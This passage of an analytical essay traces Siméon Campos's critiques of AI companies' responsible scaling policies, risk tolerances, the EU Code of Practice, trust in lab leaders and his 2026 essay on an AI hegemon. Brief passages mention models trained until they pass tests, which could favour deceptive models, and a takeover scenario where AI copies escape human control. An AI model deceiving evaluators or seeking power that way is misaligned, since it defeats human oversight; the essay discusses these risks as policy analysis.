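Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, agreed with some of this criticism. He wrote that voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation, that a competent state would already be regulating, and that people could reasonably object to calling a 1 per cent risk of extinction "responsible". But he thought a very good RSP, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. He also expected RSPs to make effective regulation easier, by giving governments working practices to copy and getting people used to the idea that serious precautions might be necessary. If he had expected them to make it harder, he would have had "significant reservations" about them.

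Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him. He favoured RSPs as a compromise that could win over people who thought the risks small or distant, because they might agree to pause under stated conditions even if they would never agree to pause now. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. Campos replied that this was a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky and left out everyone more pessimistic. Campos did win a small concession from METR, which edited its own post to separate voluntary promises more clearly from what it wanted governments to do.

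Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote the top-voted comment under Campos's essay. He agreed that current RSPs were insufficient but thought Campos had hardly addressed the real question of whether putting them into law would make it easier to pass better laws later. Hubinger expected it would, because politicians would keep getting new chances to act as AI became more important to the economy.

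Campos said that policymakers rarely return to a bad rule once it looks good enough. Europe's cookie banners had survived for seven years even though they annoyed everyone, and EU standards normally went at least five years without an update. He also called asking labs kindly "pretty doomed", and wanted ARC to gain bargaining power through policy or the threat of bad publicity. Ten months earlier, he had favoured persuading the companies.

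Karnofsky replied to Campos that companies often revise their own policies faster than industries revise their standards. Anthropic did revise its policy quickly, issuing a second version in October 2024. Campos reviewed his own essay about a year after writing it, probably at the end of 2024, and said, "I still agree with a lot of that post". He called Anthropic's new version worse and less specific than the first, and his critics "overoptimistic". He also thought risk management had become much more mainstream in AI, thanks in large part to the UK's AI Security Institute.

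### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the third version, which came out in February 2026. It dropped the implied promise that Anthropic would pause unilaterally whenever safeguards fell short. Karnofsky said he had pushed for the change for about a year, and denied that it was a reluctant retreat.

Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy had worked when its targets were hard but achievable. It had pushed many teams to make the company's models resist jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons, and he believed they would not have done this as well without it. But the next tiers seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without a pause,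 possibly of several years, or something close to one. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do that alone while less careful rivals carried on.

He also said the promise put enormous pressure on Anthropic to find that a model hadn't crossed the line, because declaring that it had would force the company to stop or slow down at great cost. He had felt that pressure himself, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. The new policy splits the old one into recommendations for the whole industry, reports on current risk, and a roadmap of goals that Anthropic can change.

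This bears out much of what Campos wrote in 2023. He had said that a company could not be relied on to stop itself, and Karnofsky now wrote that he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. The reasoning behind the white knight clause, that a careful company shouldn't hold back while others race, had become an argument against promising to pause at all. The two men still disagree about what went wrong, since Karnofsky thought the commitments had become too rigid and ambitious for one company, while Campos had thought them too vague from the start.

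The evidence on law is less clear. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that much of the most promising regulation consisted of a requirement to have something like an RSP, but that governments had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. That roughly matches Campos's prediction that weak policies would produce weak law, but it doesn't show that RSPs were the cause. Karnofsky also found that politicians cared enormously about not slowing the industry down, so without RSPs they might have passed even less.

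### From criticism to method

Campos next turned to OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework. SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework & Some Suggestions for Improvement*, which he posted in January 2024, was noticeably more favorable. OpenAI planned to test its models each time effective computing power doubled, whereas Anthropic waited until it had quadrupled. OpenAI's board could overrule the chief executive, and the company would look for dangers that nobody had yet identified.

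SaferAI still thought OpenAI's limits were far too high. Under the framework, OpenAI would not have to improve its security before training a model that could help an undergraduate make a biological weapon. SaferAI wanted military-level security for such models. It also warned against retraining a model only until it passed a test it had failed, since this could favour models that are good at passing tests, including deceptive models.

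In March 2025 Campos and his colleagues published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which adapts established risk management to advanced AI. It separates risk tolerance from key risk indicators, which in his view AI companies had confused under the name "risk thresholds". Risk tolerance is the amount and probability of harm that someone has decided to accept. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a test score. Campos gave another example in a comment, saying a company could require that fewer than five bioterrorists a year get past its model's safeguards.

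Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tolerance is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than a thousand people. If each bioterrorist who gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 50,000 chance of carrying out such an attack, the cap on how many get past must be five. If a better model raises each one's chance to 1 in 10,000, the cap has to fall to one, although the tolerance hasn't changed. A company that writes down only the cap could leave it at five and unintentionally accept five times the risk it meant to tolerate.

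The example has a weakness, because a company can count only the bioterrorists it detects. One with poor monitoring would look safer than one with good monitoring, so companies would also need to estimate how many they missed.

SaferAI's company ratings apply the same ideas. In its 2025 scores for twelve companies' safety policies, the highest was 35 per cent, for Anthropic, and the lowest was 8 per cent. SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent just by adopting the best practices already found among the twelve. Hardly any had set a numerical risk tolerance, which was the first thing Campos had asked for in 2023. By 2025 it was normal for a large developer to publish a safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

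### The European Code

In the same discussion of risk thresholds, Campos wrote that RSPs had made "a confused notion" standard, that nobody could correct it once it had entered policy debates, and that the EU's Code of Practice was flawed as a result. Here he was comparing the Code with what it could have been. When he called it a major success in August 2025, he was comparing it with the promises companies made in Seoul.

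The text of the Code gives him some support. It requires companies to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from each systemic risk. Companies must also define tiers to help them judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must base these tiers on what a model can do, but including risk estimates is optional. A company can therefore sign and follow the Code without ever stating what chance of a catastrophe it accepts.

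The duties behind the Code are binding. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, whereas the US nuclear regulator sets one for damage to a reactor core.

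## Comments and a 2026 essay: trust in companies and concentration of power

European law sets no limit on the chance of catastrophe a company may accept, so a lot depends on the people who run the companies. Campos has judged these people mostly in short LessWrong comments, which can be dated roughly from their order and the events they mention.

### A test for the heads of AI companies

Probably in the first half of 2025, Campos, writing as simeon_c, suggested that people should think less about what the head of an AI company ultimately wants and more about what that person will give up. He thought that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would have "mostly good values" if he ruled the world without competition, and cited Altman's work on fusion power and basic income. But in his view, a leader's ultimate values matter mainly after somebody has won the race. Until then, a company can always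 gain more expected power by giving up some safety or some of the benefits it might have shared, and Campos expected this to be especially true late in the race. He wanted to know how willing a leader was to pass up that extra power.

On this test, some of the evidence people usually cite is weak, because only a choice between safety and power reveals much about a leader. Campos wrote that Altman and other leaders sympathetic to safety often pay for good safety research because it doesn't reduce their power.

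A commenter replied that reasonableness matters too, including how well leaders respond to evidence and resist motivated reasoning. Campos agreed and said he hadn't meant his factor was the only one. The addition matters because a leader could sincerely want to give up power for safety but never do it because they wrongly believe every rival is more dangerous.

### DeepMind, slightly ahead of Anthropic

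Around the same time, Campos wrote that he was now "trusting Google DeepMind slightly more than Anthropic" to do what was right for AI safety. He accused Anthropic of breaking a promise not to push the frontier meaningfully, being obsessed with automating AI research, and doing "shady" policy work. He also objected that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had openly called for being first to build self-improving AI. He supposed that Anthropic did all this for values he would mostly share, but by his test those values hardly count in its favor.

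He thought Google, as a big corporation, was less likely to make a sudden bid for power and more likely to comply with regulation. It already had the computing power, money and talent to build AGI, so its incentives wouldn't get worse. He also credited DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, with speaking consistently in public about risk and the need for international bodies like the nuclear inspectorate IAEA and the physics laboratory CERN.

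Campos's weakest charge is that Anthropic broke a promise. In about March 2024, he had reread the company's responsible scaling policy in what he called "hairsplitting mode" and found no sentence committing it not to increase extreme risks significantly. He concluded that if a commitment wasn't literally there, readers should assume it didn't exist. A commenter agreed that Anthropic had never explicitly and publicly promised to hold back, but thought it had made deceptive statements about its intentions, partly in private conversations. Anthropic had written that it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but only to explain why it generally didn't publish capabilities research. By Campos's own rule that isn't a promise, so his charge would have been stronger if he had accused the company of misleading people.

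Campos bases his charge about policy work largely on what people told him. In an earlier exchange, posting as simeon_c, he asked Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, how much he knew about the company's policy work. Nanda answered that he had heard bits of gossip and wasn't confident that he understood any of it. He had been somewhat sad to see Amodei and Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, say that it was too early to regulate, if he had understood them correctly. He also thought it "totally plausible" that Anthropic did more harm than good, though he didn't think this set it apart. Campos replied that a surprising number of people at the organisations he thought did the best AI policy work had told him that Anthropic's was "mostly anti-helpful". *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes other critics' more specific accusation that Clark made a false claim about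 how RAISE, a New York AI safety bill, would affect small companies.

*AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* supports Campos on one point. Anthropic rents its computers, unlike Google, which owns its own, and could be in trouble if its supplier became a competitor. But the post also credits Anthropic with a stronger safety culture than Google's, a point Campos left out. Culture matters to his test because employees who care about safety can make it harder for a leader to choose power.

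Campos's distrust of Anthropic seems settled. He expressed it in several comments, including one that accused the LessWrong and effective altruism communities of misjudging Anthropic's character as they had once misjudged OpenAI's. He stated his preference for DeepMind in only one comment and called it slight, so it is better read as his judgement at the time.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

About a year earlier, in the spring of 2024, Campos had tried to get someone rewarded for a sacrifice of this kind. He spent ten minutes writing a "quick take", LessWrong's format for short informal posts, about Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had just left OpenAI and had apparently refused to sign its exit agreement. Campos suggested that funders give Kokotajlo money or public recognition so that others would refuse too.

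Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up was probably worth at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. He had wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, then saw a copy of the agreement and described it. By her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on 17 May 2024, it banned former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Altman responded that OpenAI had been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month and invited worried former employees to contact him. Campos later wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to give Kokotajlo's equity back.

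Campos thought Piper had probably taken her first hints from the discussion under his post, and asked her to confirm or deny it. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that his post led to her reporting or to the company's changes. Piper had the agreement, which nobody in the discussion had posted, and if Altman's account is accurate, the company may have begun changing its terms before Campos wrote anything. Campos has a better claim to credit for the 85 per cent figure, which Kokotajlo gave in answer to his question and which spread widely on Twitter.

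### Anthropic's six-week delay

Kokotajlo now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. In December 2026 the group estimated the effect of a decision that is a good case for trying out Campos's test.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, OpenAI's two-week training pause, which Kahn (2026) reported that August, had followed a hack.

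Anthropic therefore gave up six weeks of work on its next model while its competitors were free to continue. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which could reduce its sales. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful). This wait is short, but it is directly relevant to Campos's complaint that Anthropic was obsessed with automating AI research.

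The AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and the delay didn't bind anyone else.

But the estimate is about the benefit to the world, and Campos's test is about how much the company gives up. A company that slows down alone can fall well behind its rivals and make almost nobody safer, since they keep going. Outsiders can't easily tell how far the delay set Anthropic back. It gave up a lot if it was ready to start in November and left its chips idle, but much less if it spent the time on experiments that will improve the January run. The delay is modest evidence against Campos's claim that Anthropic is very willing to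 sacrifice the common good for power. It doesn't show that he ranked Anthropic and DeepMind wrongly, which would take a comparable choice by DeepMind.

After earlier, temporary slowdowns at Anthropic, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic has itself suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The leading companies would have to join, and outsiders could verify the slowdowns. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". Six weeks is only weak evidence against that view.

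### How a company could outgrow its rivals

Campos's mid-2026 essay *Will There Be an AI Hegemon?* considers whether rivals could limit leaders' power if the leaders won't limit it themselves. Its heading, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, refers to a public debate between the investor Gavin Baker and Anthropic's Amodei and Sholto Douglas about whether AI would leave a single dominant company. Campos defined a hegemon as a company or government that uses superintelligence to gain so much power that no rival or coalition can effectively constrain it.

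He compared the leader's power and how fast it is growing with how readily its rivals unite, which he called "coalescability", and how strong they would be together. "Escape velocity" is the point at which the leader's power sustains itself and rivals can no longer stop it. The leader becomes a hegemon if it reaches that point before its rivals recognise the threat, join forces and act.

Speed matters because enemies unite if they have time. Campos's main example was the United States and the Soviet Union, which fought Nazi Germany together despite their hostility. Napoleon also expanded quickly at first, but lost once his advance slowed and his opponents could organise.

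Campos then ascribed three beliefs to people at Anthropic to explain why they might expect one company to win. The first is that superintelligence will replace so much human labour that a start-up can no longer beat a large company by being cleverer or more agile. The difficulty of coordinating people normally limits a firm's size, and fast AI agents would relax that limit. The second is that AI has begun to improve itself and will keep accelerating growth. The third is that AI researchers better than any human will arrive between 2027 and 2029. Campos gave those dates as part of Anthropic's thinking, not as his own forecast.

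If the beliefs are true, he wrote, a company with $10 billion in revenue in 2025 could reach tens of trillions in less than four years. He thought a hegemon much less likely if the transition took ten years. To grow from $10 billion to $10 trillion, the low end of his range, a company would have to multiply its revenue by about 5.6 every year for four years, or double it every year for ten.

| Years after the start | Revenue if the rise takes four years | Revenue if it takes ten |
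|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $56 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $316 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $1.8 trillion | $80 billion |
| 4 | $10 trillion | $160 billion |

If its rivals need three years to unite, then on the slow path they would face a company much smaller than Google is today. On the fast path, the company would have $1.8 trillion in revenue and be a year away from $10 trillion.

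Anthropic has so far kept up with the fast path. Campos said its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, or about 39 per cent a month, and by mid-August Kahn's newsletter put the company on course for $65 billion a year. If the five months began at the end of 2025 and the figures are comparable, growth had slowed to about 13 per cent a month. That rate would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but a few months of growth can't show that it will last for four years. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a company earning tens of trillions would need customers who had become far richer or had stopped buying many other things.

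The essay is weaker on how rivals unite. Campos saw early resistance in Meta's price war, a largely symbolic alliance of big AI companies around open-weight models, and the US government's disputes with Anthropic. But he also took Anthropic's ability to prevail in those disputes as evidence that its power might be unprecedented. He could fit either outcome into his theory, so the disputes don't test it much. He proposed tracking companies' revenue growth and countries' shares of AI computing power, but neither measures whether rivals are getting better at acting together, which matters as much to his conclusion as growth does.

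### Copies, companies and governments

One commenter pointed out that copies of the same AI, or different AIs from one company, could probably coordinate much better than people, or than AIs from competing companies. Campos first took this as another version of his point about fast agents. The commenter replied that speed helps every company's AIs work together, but easier cooperation among one company's AIs gives that company an extra advantage as it grows. Campos then admitted he had missed this.

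Another commenter added that this holds for AIs that follow instructions, because they can delegate to copies, and for AIs that share good values, because they can trust each other. Better alignment, the work of making AI do what people want, could then make a hegemon more likely. Campos's essay doesn't address that problem.

Campos had written that a fast transition would produce an American hegemon, while one lasting decades would give China and middle-sized powers time to improve their position. A commenter saw no reason to expect a country to win. The commenter argued that after a fast transition the hegemon probably wouldn't be human in any sense, and that if it was human, it would more likely be the AI's developer than the government of the developer's home country.

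Campos answered that it was still undecided whether a company or the US government would prevail. He thought a company far ahead of the next one had enormous bargaining power, as Anthropic's disputes with the Department of War showed. If OpenAI caught up and the two stayed level, he expected power to go to groups within the US government together with a few critical groups of developers. He agreed that a faster transition favoured a company, which weakens the essay's claim about an American hegemon unless the company and the state act as one. He did not respond to the possibility that no human would be in control, which is odd because his own takeover scenario ended that way after governments failed to unite against copies of an AI.

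He had once been more favourable to hegemony. In early 2024 he called a dominant power or coalition "the most stable state" and found it "quite desirable", because the threat of being crushed discourages wars. He preferred Western democracies in that role, despite their abuses, and thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that somebody would develop AGI during a global war. The essay suggests that a slower transition with several strong powers may be better for everyone, Americans included, because hegemons tend to abuse their power. The two views are less opposed than they look, because in 2024 he was defending a group of states whose citizens could criticise them without going to jail, whereas nobody can constrain the hegemon in the essay. Between the two, he also liked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a coalition that would build several AGIs in step, because it reduced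 the concentration of power.

### A pause that voters might like

Shortly before the essay, simeon_c commented that stopping AI deployments might be one of Donald Trump's "most popular moves politically", and that he could easily imagine a pause in developing more capable AI being "very popular" too. He cited no polls and didn't say whether he wanted a pause himself. In 2022, by contrast, he had advised against raising the dangers of AGI with the general public.

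The guess had some basis. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* describes a varied, bipartisan group of pause advocates whose worries include jobs and the environment, and notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has repeated AI safety campaigners' arguments in the Senate. Many of these people would want a pause for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, and they might accept one that protected jobs or limited data centres but allowed the most dangerous research to continue.
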